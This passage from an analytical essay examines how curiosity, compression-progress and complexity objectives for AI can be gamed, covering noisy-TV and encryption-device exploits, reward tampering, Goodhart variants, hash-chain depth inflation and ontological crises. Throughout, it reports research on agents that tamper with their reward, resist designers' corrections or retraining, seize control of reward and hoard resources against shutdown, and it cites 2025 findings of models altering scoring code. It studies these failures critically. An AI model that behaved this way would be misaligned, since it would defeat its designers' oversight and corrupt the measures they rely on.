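Researchers have tested simpler versions of these problems with agents that learn by trial and error. Many of these agents receive a curiosity reward for prediction errors, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 work, so any source of noise attracts them. The usual example is a television that shows random images.

Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put such a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Before prediction, they processed the images with either a fixed random network or one that learned features useful for identifying the action the agent had just taken. With the television in the maze, both versions took far longer to learn to reach the maze's reward, though in some long runs the agents eventually learned to collect it consistently.

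The second kind of processing should ignore noise that the agent can't influence. It fails when the agent can change the channel, because the agent's actions then affect what is on the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

Burda and colleagues add that a non-random environment can also cause this problem, because events can be unpredictable to an agent that has a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a limited view of the environment. An encrypted stream is therefore as attractive as static to an agent that seeks prediction errors, even if the agent never receives the key.

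A related problem arises when an agent keeps triggering unpredictable effects with its own actions instead of exploring. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls the television version the "couch-potato" issue and credits the term to Savinov and colleagues (2018). To prevent it, the paper trains the agent to represent successive images as similarly as possible, so the television's random images all end up near one average representation, which is easy to predict. In effect, this coarse-graining treats all the images as the same. It works because random images have nothing in common except that they follow one another, but it could hide a meaningful signal that changes quickly.

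Another remedy is to reward visits to rarely seen states. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* reports that this reliably keeps agents away from the television in small grid worlds, but that counting visits isn't feasible in many environments with large numbers of distinct states. The paper's own approach uses estimates of *aleatoric uncertainty*, the part of uncertainty that learning can't remove. With a perfect estimate, the agent would get no reward from static, but it could still get reward from Yudkowsky's device, because its uncertainty about the encrypted stream disappears when it learns the key.

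### Interestingness in 2026

Curiosity rewards have become relevant to AI systems that generate their own training data, because such systems must decide what to study next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that earlier scores come too late to guide that choice, because they measure progress after the system has used the computing time. It redefines interestingness as the compression progress a system can expect from studying something further.

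To predict this progress, they track how the shortest description found so far shrinks as the search continues, counting each drop in length as a discovery. Their main result is that the chance of another discovery falls exponentially with the *stagnation length*, which is how far the search has gone since the last one, measured in bits of model complexity. Ten more bits without a discovery make another one about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect this chance.

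To see whether this holds at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length in three simple programming systems, including about 120 million programs for one system and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck. Each program had a limit of 100,000 steps. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and the expected progress shrank as the gap grew. None of the programs could choose its own data or gain anything from a high score, so the experiments don't test how easily an optimizer could game the new definition.

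The new definition still has free parameters. It requires a prior over the strings that might turn up, and whoever picks the prior can make the same object interesting or boring. One natural prior favors short strings, and another favors strings with short programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber show that for the same record of discoveries, the second prior predicts about g(g − 1)/4 times as much further progress as the first, where g is the number of bits between the best description so far and the model complexity that the search has reached. If g is 100, the factor is about 2,500. A third prior, which also penalizes running time, predicts almost no further progress.

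The change also leaves the encryption device in place, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't discuss the device. They say an object is most interesting when it reveals new regularities in what the system already knows, which is what the key does for a stored stream. Once the agent has the key, it can learn nothing more from that stream, so the stream immediately becomes boring. But they also suggest a system should track how recently it made substantial progress on a task. If the task is "watch the device", the last breakthrough is never more than a few seconds old. Some existing systems use the size of the latest improvement instead, and the device does equally well by that measure.

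A system could learn to recognize the device's output and predict that it will yield nothing worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow for something like this when they say that experience with a kind of data can supply a more specific prior. However, the device's output does lead to compression progress, so a system that learned only to predict progress would learn to favor it. Somebody would have to mark this progress as worthless, as Looks proposed.

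Another option is to have a language model rate how interesting the data is. The OMNI framework does this, relying on the sense of what is worthwhile and new that language models pick up from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, and a language model would probably reject an endless supply of encrypted zeros. But they doubt that human taste is a good guide to what an artificial system can learn from, or that it extends to fields people haven't explored. An optimizer could also raise its score without compressing anything, by finding material that the language model wrongly rates as interesting.

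## Would an optimizer have a reason to change how it is measured?

An optimizer that can change a free parameter may have no reason to. If it compares futures using its current objective, it won't prefer a future that scores higher only because the parameter was changed. This argument holds when the objective specifies its own settings. If the designers leave the settings open, an optimizer can change them while still pursuing the same objective.

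### The case for leaving the settings alone

The usual argument concerns utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an AI system will try to preserve its utility function, because adopting a different one would make its future self work toward something else. A book-loving agent that adopted the goal of burning books would destroy what it now values. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a machine that maximizes paperclips. The machine would keep its goal if asked whether to switch to preserving ecosystems, because it would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result.

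Whether an optimizer has a reason to change how it is measured depends on how its goal is defined. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the register, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly, but if its goal is to win games, it gains nothing by changing the register.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference in two formulas. P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) is the probability that the agent then observes reward r:

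value of a to a reward maximizer = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

value of a to a utility maximizer = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

The observed reward doesn't appear in the utility maximizer's formula, so this agent has no reason to tamper with a reward sensor.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes defining utility over an agent's learned model of the world, since no agent can see the state of the world directly. In its example, a world has three true-or-false variables that follow a nearly regular cycle. The agent can observe two of them and earns a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It also has a switch that replaces its observations with whatever it likes. It guesses correctly about 99% of the time with the switch off but only half the time with it on, so it leaves the switch off. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares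 this with Hibbard's own reason for not taking methamphetamine, which is that he cares about his health and his wife now and expects that addiction would stop him caring about them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose reward function can change while they run. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for bringing objects to the goal area, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial numbers reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also flip either number by standing on a particular square.

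| Agent | Numbers it uses to judge a future | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward maximizer | those in force when each reward arrives | sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present-reward agent that foresees its later choices | those in force now | avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Present-reward agent that plans as if its goal will never change | those in force now | lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

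Θₜ stands for the numbers at time t, and k is the time at which the agent is deciding. The standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the other two maximize the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Everitt and colleagues call the second formula current-reward-function optimization and credit it to Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

The agent that keeps collecting rocks illustrates a drawback of goal preservation. It protects its settings from its designers as well as from itself, so if the designers of a complexity objective chose the wrong reference machine, an agent like this would have a reason to stop them from correcting it. Hibbard describes a similar conflict. Designers may program an agent to refine its utility function as its model of the world improves, but the agent may calculate that deleting that instruction would better serve its present,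 rougher function.

### The three readings

On the fixed reading, the objective is C(w; p₀), and the objection succeeds because persuading the world to adopt a different computer doesn't change program lengths on p₀.

The result for agents that foresee their later choices assumes that the settings don't directly affect the rest of the world, carry no information about what will happen in it, and don't themselves count toward the reward. A score for the complexity of the whole world is a small exception, because the file that stores the settings is part of the world and so counts toward the reward. On an ordinary machine, overwriting a one-megabyte settings file with random noise could add about eight million bits to the world's Kolmogorov complexity. But overwriting an equally simple file of the same size elsewhere would add as much without changing what the agent later pursues, so the agent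 has no special reason to choose the settings file.

On the found reading, the objective is C(w; p(w)), where the world supplies the settings. In the earlier toy example, leaving today's computer in general use scored 4 and replacing it scored 6. Both scores are on the agent's current objective, so goal preservation gives the agent a reason to replace the computer.

On the chosen reading, the agent counts the best score it can get by choosing both the world and the settings, which was 9 in the toy example. If the designers fixed today's computer as the reference machine, that score would fall to 4. The agent would therefore have a reason to resist the change and keep its freedom to choose the settings.

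Omohundro allows for objectives like these. One of his exceptions to goal preservation is an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero, so it does best by changing that function. He calls such goals very obscure and thinks designers would probably not want to build them. But a complexity objective can refer to its own measuring process through ordinary wording, such as "program length on the most widely used computer".

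### When there is no present setting

An instruction to maximize complexity doesn't yet rank possible worlds if it doesn't specify a machine. We therefore can't say that adopting a new machine gains nothing by the current machine's standards, because there is no current machine.

Hibbard notes a similar problem in his own example, where he defines the agent's utility by the description "the environment variable that is not observed". This must match exactly one variable in the model the agent learns, but it could match none or several, so the designers must make an assumption about the world in advance. The description "the shortest program" has the same problem, since every universal machine has its own shortest program for a string.

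Suppose the designers tell the agent to measure complexity with whichever computer is most common when it makes each decision. The agent then gains nothing directly by replacing that computer. But if it foresees its later choices, it has a reason to keep today's computer in use, because otherwise its future self would maximize a different score. It might therefore oppose better computers. An agent that plans as if its goal will never change wouldn't have this reason.

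An agent rewarded for compression progress can't use its present settings in this way, because the reward compares an old compressor with a new one. If the agent used its present compressor for both, its reward would always be zero. A designer can fix the rule for calculating progress but has to let the compressor change. The agent would then still have a reason to watch the encrypted stream.

Designers could also make the agent treat the right settings as an unknown fact and learn about them from people. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes the reward its designers intend, according to its current beliefs. In the grid example, if it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that predicts which reward function would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless plan,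 then maximizes that function. Under assumptions like those above, neither agent can improve its score by steering what it learns, but either might use undesirable means to get more information, such as interrogating the user.

For a complexity objective, inferring the designers' intentions helps if they have a machine in mind but haven't described it well. Even then, the agent needs a rule for interpreting what people tell it. The designers have to supply that rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from data. If the designers have no particular machine in mind, there is no intended machine for the agent to infer.

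### Is goal preservation rational?

Even when an agent's goals are clear, some philosophers doubt that rationality requires it to keep them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she still paints on the first day, as her goal requires. She leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal of painting it.

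In a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still has the goal and pressing the button is necessary to achieve it. Another commenter distinguishes agents that judge the future by their current values from agents that judge each moment by the values they will have then. The commenter notes that an agent of the second kind would want to change itself immediately so that its goals became very easy to achieve, as the standard reward maximizer does in the grid example.

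In *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, Southan makes the more modest claim that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, but abandoning it isn't irrational. If this is right, an agent that measures complexity on p₀ could drop p₀ without making a mistake. But it wouldn't gain anything by doing so, so the argument doesn't give it a reason to change the settings.

### Wireheading, Goodhart's law or neither?

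Whether changing a setting is wireheading depends on what counts as part of the process that produces or records the score. Everitt and colleagues point out that a description of the agent's world alone isn't enough to decide this. In the grid example, standing on a special square counts as tampering only because the designers treat the two numbers as part of the reward function and assume that the agent will leave them alone. They call it gaming when an agent gets unintended reward without influencing the reward function.

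By this standard, replacing the most widely used computer to raise a complexity score is wireheading if the designers assumed that the optimizer wouldn't interfere with that computer. Picking a convenient reference machine is wireheading if the designers expected somebody else to pick. But if they knowingly left the choice to the optimizer, picking the machine that gives the highest score isn't wireheading, because it violates none of their assumptions.

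Goodhart's law raises the different question of whether the score still tracks what somebody wanted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a goal and the measure used for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the person pursuing the goal the regulator.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In one version, called metric manipulation, the regulator changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades instead of helping students learn. A person who adopted complexity as an ethical aim and then measured it on a machine with a billion bits of padding would be making the same mistake.

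*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when another agent with different goals breaks the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. Rewarding an AI system for complexity can lead to a version called the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent changes something that affects the measure but that the regulator hadn't observed or had assumed was constant. A free parameter that the designers took for granted fits this description well.

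*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a measure contains error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favorable errors. For example, the complexity of the same world, measured on a hundred ordinary machines, might always fall within a few hundred bits of a million. An optimizer that reports the highest of these scores gains up to a few hundred bits without changing anything, which is a mild problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. The harm is slight if the discrepancy is normally distributed, but if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher score tends to mean less of the goal. An optimizer that designs its own machine can make the discrepancy as large as it likes.

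*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The encryption device is an example. People who make a lot of compression progress have usually learned something worth knowing, but the device produces far more progress than any ordinary source and teaches the agent almost nothing. Another example is an optimizer that fills a record with noise to maximize Kolmogorov complexity on a fixed machine. Redesigning the machine is not an example, because it can inflate the score of an ordinary world.

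Changing a setting is therefore mainly a causal problem when people change it in their own measure, but mainly an adversarial problem when an AI system changes it in the measure its designers use.

### If measured complexity is itself the goal

All four variants assume that the regulator has a goal and uses the measure as a stand-in for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law similarly, as optimization amplifying slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want. But someone who believes that measured complexity is the final good seems to want exactly what the score measures, so it is unclear what an inflated score would fail to capture.

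One could answer that measured complexity captures everything that matters. A blank page would then become enormously valuable when measured on a machine with enough padding, and lose that value when measured on one without the padding. This is hard to accept if we think a world's value depends only on what the world is like.

They could say that only complexity on a particular machine p₀ matters. Complexity on p₀ would then be the goal, and Goodhart's law would apply again because a score on any other machine can differ from it. But they would need a reason for choosing p₀.

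They could also avoid choosing one machine and accept only the comparisons that come out the same on every reasonable machine. In the toy example, replacing today's computer was a loss on both machines, even though it raised the reported score. This explains what went wrong without settling which of the two computers is correct. However, the rule leaves many pairs of worlds unranked, and somebody still has to exclude machines with surcharges, which could reverse comparisons that come out the same on all the ordinary machines.

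Or they could say that complexity matters because it usually accompanies life, knowledge or art, and an inflated score doesn't capture those. Vidal and Delahaye could easily give this answer, since their argument starts from books, species and artworks that people already want to preserve. But complexity would then be an ordinary proxy, and they want it to be valuable in itself.

### After the score is secure

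Suppose an agent has taken control of how it is measured. What would it do next?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. In their example, a box displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera sends this number to the agent as its reward. As long as the camera points at the box, the agent can't tell whether its goal is to raise the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. The reward then goes up, which suggests that only the number the camera sees matters. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

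Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that already receives the highest possible reward can still gain by making an interruption less likely. If it has a 99.9% chance of keeping its reward, more guards and spare power supplies might raise this to 99.99%, and it has no better use for the resources. Ring and Orseau's agents with delusion boxes ended up in a similar position, with only survival left to work on.

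A complexity score with a maximum, such as negentropy with a fixed grouping, could lead to the same behavior if the agent cares about the reported number. If the score has no maximum, the agent can always raise it further. If the agent adds n bits of padding to its reference machine and stores n as an ordinary binary number, each extra bit of memory lets it roughly double n, so it would have a reason to turn more and more of the world into storage for n.

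Critics doubt that intelligence alone leads an agent to change how it is measured. Some give the example of a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. An agent could likewise hypothesize that its goal is the reward signal without wanting to act on that hypothesis. Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents may avoid faking their reward signals because they don't know how or because they realize that doing so would serve their present values badly. He calls this argument speculative.

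The monk example assumes that the agent already values something other than reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the reward, so it has no such values to protect. They also discuss ways to avoid the problem, including making the agent care only about the near future, having it imitate people, and making it averse to risk, but they have concerns about all of them.

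### Systems that learn by training

An AI system trained with rewards needn't have reward as its goal. Training adjusts the system so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. A system trained to play chess could learn to prefer winning positions, or acquire good habits, without having any goal that involves reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers and says it led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

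This weakens any direct inference that an agent trained on a complexity reward wants a high complexity score. But a system with some other goal could have a reason to control its reward. For example, if it expects further training to change its goals, it might try to control its rewards to prevent that change. A system that learns to judge its success by how much reward it gets may also pursue reward in practice, whatever its underlying goal.

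Training can also make tampering a habit, because a system that gets a higher score by altering a setting becomes more likely to do it again. The designers may have intended the fixed reading, but if the system could change the settings during training, they have rewarded it for acting on the found reading.

In several documented cases from 2025, AI agents changed how people scored them. These were task scores, such as how fast a program ran or whether it passed a test, and none of the cases involved a complexity objective.

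AI models began manipulating how they are measured fairly recently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its results probably don't include such manipulation, because the models it studied weren't powerful enough. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that new models had tampered with timers and scoring code. OpenAI's o3 exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see their full scoring code.

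These cases are evidence that AI agents can find and change the settings that determine their score. They are weaker evidence about motive, because an agent could behave this way either to get a high score or out of a habit from training.

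## If every parameter is fixed in advance, what can still be gamed?

Fixing every parameter in advance stops an optimizer from raising its score by changing them, which gives a strong guarantee for compression progress. But the optimizer can still look for unwanted things that score highly, such as a long, useless computation. The parameters can also lose their meaning if the optimizer adopts a new model of physics.

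### Progress on sealed data

An agent rewarded for compressing its own observations can earn a very high reward by watching a device that encrypts data and then reveals the key. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prevent this by measuring progress on test data from a source, Q, that the designers fix in advance and the agent can't select, alter or inspect. The agent may train on anything else.

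Let θₜ be the agent's model after t rounds of learning, and let E(θₜ) be its average loss on data from Q, which measures how badly it predicts them. The reward in round t is

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

The reward is positive when the loss falls and negative when it rises. Over three rounds, the total is

[E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + [E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ₃)

The intermediate losses cancel over any number of rounds, so the total reward equals the improvement from the first model to the last, whatever the agent did along the way. The total is also finite, because the loss can't fall below a certain level. If some of the test data are noise, the agent gets a little reward for learning its probabilities and nothing after that.

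In practice the designers have only a sample of n items from Q. Let Δ be the largest difference between the sample loss and the true loss for any model the agent could reach. The total reward still depends only on the first and last models. The sample can overstate the first model's loss by at most Δ and understate the last model's loss by at most Δ, so

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

This error doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Mittal and Gupta checked both arguments with the proof assistant Lean.

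The size of Δ depends on how many models the agent could reach. If there are N of them and losses lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R × √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

The experiments cap the loss at about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models and 512 test items, 2Δ is at most about 0.94 with 95% probability. A hundred times as many items would reduce this limit to 0.094. A large neural network can become so many different models that the formula may give no useful limit.

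Mittal and Gupta tested the reward on puzzles in which a model must learn how one colored grid turns into another. Twenty-four families of puzzles had a rule to learn, and eight were pure noise. A scheduler used the reward to decide which family to train on next. When the reward was prediction error, 50% of the training went to noise. With sealed progress, 22% did, slightly less than the 25% expected from random choice. The final models got 33.8% of the relevant cells right with prediction error, 37.6% with random choice and 38.7% with sealed progress, so sealed progress was only slightly better than using no reward.

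Other experiments removed the theorem's conditions one at a time. Scoring the agent's progress on its own training data gave a score between 29 and 30, about 40 times its real progress, which was a drop of 0.72 to 0.74 in the loss on the sealed data. In the most biased version, the loss on the sealed data rose slightly.

Ignoring negative rewards lets an agent collect unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. In a test of this cycle, the model ended 0.07 worse than it began but collected a total reward of 1.42.

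A test set that the agent can query repeatedly is also unsafe, even if the agent sees only its score. An attacker that made 8,000 queries to a set of 200 items overstated its progress by 3.24, against a calculated limit of 1.64, and it exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker had found models whose sample loss was much further from the true loss than the calculation allowed. Rounding the scores stopped the attack, and so did releasing a score only once or scoring each query on a fresh subsample. A bigger test set also helped. The attacker succeeded in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

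The theorem proves that the reward reflects real learning about Q, but not that Q is worth learning about. If the designers filled Q with entries from a telephone directory, the agent would earn its reward by memorizing telephone numbers. Mittal and Gupta say that Q may not capture everything a deployer cares about, and that an agent that satisfies the bound need not be safe. The theorem also assumes that the test data is sealed, so somebody still has to keep the agent away from it.

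The method doesn't carry over easily to a score for the complexity of the world. Sealing works because the agent has no influence over the data, but an optimizer meant to make the world more complex has to change what the score measures.

### Depth relative to humanity

The 2014 forum proposal for an all-powerful machine scores the world. Let u be a description of the universe and h a description of humanity. D(u) is the logical depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth when the computer receives h as free input. The first version, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, rewarded a high ratio of D(u/h) to D(u).

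A commenter found a way to exploit the formula by disguising a deep string as noise, as with the string carried into a room in the earlier example. If h contains the random string needed to recover the deep one, the disguised string has low depth without h and high depth with it. The optimizer could therefore score very well by covering the world in apparent noise. Freezing h would not have helped, because the trick uses random details already in h. The author agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formula.

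The revised proposal, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, turns the formula around:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Here the designers fix h when they set the objective. The score is the number of computing steps saved by knowing about humanity.

The author compares two equally deep futures. In one, human life carries on for a few thousand years. In the other, machines have wiped out humanity and covered the Earth with crystals that power the production of grey goo. The quickest way to compute the first future is to continue from humanity as it is now, so h saves a lot of work there but almost none in the second. The author adds that a thorough h would contain human values somewhere, so nobody would have to identify them first. The author claims only that g would keep humanity in existence, not that it would produce a utopia.

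Another commenter objected that physics and human brains are inefficient computers, so the shortest computation would probably bypass both. The author suggested using a physics simulator as the reference machine, arguing that no computer built within our physics could be faster than it.

The best-known objection in the discussion involves hash functions, which turn any data into a short string that looks random, typically of 256 bits. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes *key stretching*, in which a computer hashes a password, then keeps hashing the result, perhaps 10,000 times, to slow down anyone trying to guess it. The commenter said that the optimizer would repeatedly hash h in this way and fill the universe with the result. Knowing h would make the universe much easier to compute, but the computation wouldn't need to use anything interesting about humanity.

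The author doubted this because it matters whether the final hash is random in the technical sense, and because filling the universe with copies wouldn't add depth. Someone replied that the optimizer would keep hashing instead of making copies.

The author's doubts are justified, but the formula has a worse problem. A single 256-bit hash is shallow because a program can simply quote it, so copies of it earn almost nothing. More hashing doesn't help either, because g has a ceiling. One way to compute u is to compute h first and then get from h to u. D(u) is therefore at most about D(h) + D(u/h), which means that g(u) is at most about D(h). (The author gives roughly this inequality in the comments on the first post.) Many futures reach the ceiling:

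| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | g(u) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity continues for T more steps | D(h) + T | T | D(h) |
| A vault holds an exact copy of h, and nothing else happens | D(h) | about 0 | D(h) |
| The vault also holds a hash chain of N steps | D(h) + N | N | D(h) |
| Grey goo that took G steps, with no trace of humanity | G | G | about 0 |

The formula ranks human survival above grey goo, as the author wanted. But it scores a vault full of records, with nobody left alive, as highly as human survival, and the vault is probably easier to arrange.

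The table assumes a machine that does one thing at a time. A physics simulator runs everything at once, so the time it needs depends on the slowest process. Suppose life on another planet took longer to develop than humanity took to develop and live out its whole future. The simulator would need that time with or without h, so g would be about zero whatever happened to humanity.

The author also suggests replacing the fastest program with an average over all programs, weighted toward shorter ones. But this average is infinite if it is taken over running times directly. Some programs pause for an enormous time before they print u, and the longest possible pause grows faster with program length than the weights shrink. Averaging the reciprocals of the running times would avoid this.

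### Depth without a use

Hashing is a more serious problem for a score that rewards depth alone, as in the ethics of Vidal and Delahaye. Suppose an optimizer starts with 256 zeros, hashes them, hashes the result, and continues for 10¹⁵ steps. It saves every billionth value, for a total of a million values, or 32 megabytes.

A short program can reproduce this record by repeating all the hashing. A faster program could store some of the values instead of computing them, but each stored value adds 256 bits to the program and saves only a billion of the 10¹⁵ steps. With a significance level of 2,560 bits, a program could skip ten of the million gaps. The record is therefore about 10¹⁵ hashes deep, unless there is a shortcut for repeated hashing that nobody has found.

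No setting has changed, and the slow growth law holds because the computer did the work. A processor that computes ten million hashes per second would need about three years to run the chain, and would end up with 32 megabytes of uninformative numbers that look random. The optimizer could make the record ten times deeper by running the chain ten times longer, which is much easier than writing a symphony or protecting a rainforest.

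Vidal and Delahaye come close to this example when they praise Bitcoin. They say that the great logical depth of its central record, the blockchain, makes it nearly impossible to falsify, and they present this as a practical link between depth and intrinsic value. The depth comes largely from trial and error, since the computers that maintain the record search for inputs with very rare hashes and discard nearly everything they try. This makes the record hard to forge, which is useful because people have agreed to track payments with it, but a hash chain of the same depth without payments would score about as well.

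When they discuss science, Vidal and Delahaye say they value effort that is "well-formed and well-informed". This condition would exclude the hash chain, but it isn't part of the definition of logical depth.

### Scoring over a set of settings

Designers who can't settle on one reference machine could fix a list of machines and use the lowest score or the average. In the earlier toy example, keeping today's computer gives a lowest score of 4 and an average of 6.5, while replacing it gives 2 and 4. With either rule, the optimizer gains nothing by promoting the rival computer.

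Using the lowest score also protects against a single machine that inflates complexity. If one machine in a list of a hundred adds two million bits to the complexity of a string of a million zeros, the string's average complexity rises by 20,000 bits. Its lowest score stays low because the other machines still have short programs for the string.

If the list includes Müller's machine, which makes its built-in string look too simple, an optimizer rewarded for growth in the lowest score can still gain about a million bits by flipping one bit of that string. The designers can prevent this by calculating the growth on each machine first and then taking the smallest result, which is at most about 20 bits for this flip.

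For logical depth, using a list of machines may be little different from using just one. If one machine idles for a billion steps after every useful step, it contributes almost all of the average. If the lowest score is used instead, it will mostly come from the fastest machine.

If designers include everything to avoid choosing a list, the score no longer ranks anything. Every string has a one-bit program on some universal machine, so its lowest complexity over all universal machines is at most one bit. With the twenty coins, designers could average negentropy over every possible grouping of the rows, counting each grouping equally. Every row would then get the same average, because swapping two rows only turns one grouping into another, and twenty heads would score the same as a random row. Taking the lowest score instead would give every row zero, since one of the groupings puts all the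 rows in a single class.

Somebody has to leave some machines or groupings out, so the list of those that remain becomes a new parameter, which the designers have to fix as carefully as they would a single machine. If they defined it as "every computer in general use", an optimizer scored on the lowest result would have a reason to get rid of the computer that gave that result. Even a well-chosen list doesn't exclude noise or hash chains, since noise has high Kolmogorov complexity on every ordinary machine and a long hash chain is deep on all of them.

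### Ontological crises

Some settings refer to the world, which designers can describe only through a model. For example, a coarse-graining groups physical states, but which states there are depends on the physics. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when an agent replaces its *ontology*, its model of what the world consists of.

In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so it can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new model's terms.

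de Blanc's method is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then values a new state by the average value of the old states it corresponds to. To find a good translation, a program looks for maps in both directions that let each model predict what the other would predict, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see.

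de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are really five positions. The best translation the program found in ten runs matched the ends with the ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. But it split the middle position almost evenly between the two middle positions of the old model.

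That split doesn't affect this agent's goal, but it would affect a goal based on a coarse-graining. Suppose the designers had grouped the four positions into a left half and a right half and told the agent to maximize negentropy. With five positions, the maximum entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An agent standing at the right end has a negentropy of about 1.3 bits if the middle position belongs to the left half and about 0.7 bits if it belongs to the right half. The original grouping doesn't cover the middle position, so an agent allowed to assign it can nearly double its score without moving by choosing the left half.

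The usual argument that agents preserve their goals doesn't settle which translation of the old goal to use, because the old goal doesn't rank them. An ordinary reference machine doesn't need translating, since it is a mathematical object and program lengths on it don't depend on physics. But the encoding that turns the world into a string does, and so does a description of humanity like h. A physics simulator used as the reference machine would also be out of date.

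The designers could fix the translation rule in advance. De Blanc suggests translating the agent's goal, before the agent is turned on, into every model it might adopt. The rule is then another setting, and the designers have to anticipate the models. De Blanc also calls the corridor method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

Another option is to define the score by the agent's raw observations, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate its observations. The agent could instead keep its first model forever and force new evidence to fit it, but then it might understand the world badly. Stating the goal in terms of elementary particles is also difficult. Tegmark (2014) points out in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that we would have to say which arrangements of particles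 count as "life" or "meaning".

Some quantities should be easier to translate than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a variable in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Roughly, we must be able to work out the variable's value from each of several parts of the world, and once we know that value, learning about one part must not help us predict the others. Temperature in a well-mixed gas comes close, because we can estimate it from either of two samples, and once we know it, one sample is little help in predicting the other. But such variables don't always exist, and a grouping that designers chose for convenience may not correspond to one.

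## Does fixing the parameters require value judgments by the designers?

Fixing the parameters in advance gives the designers a choice that the optimizer would otherwise make. Vidal and Delahaye want a value that any agent could adopt, and they say that logical depth is purely mathematical and needs no reference to cognitive agents such as humans. If complexity is a value of this kind, designers should be able to fix its parameters without consulting anyone's preferences. They could do that if mathematics or physics determined the right settings, or if the remaining choices were conventions that made no moral difference.

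### Müller's search for a natural machine

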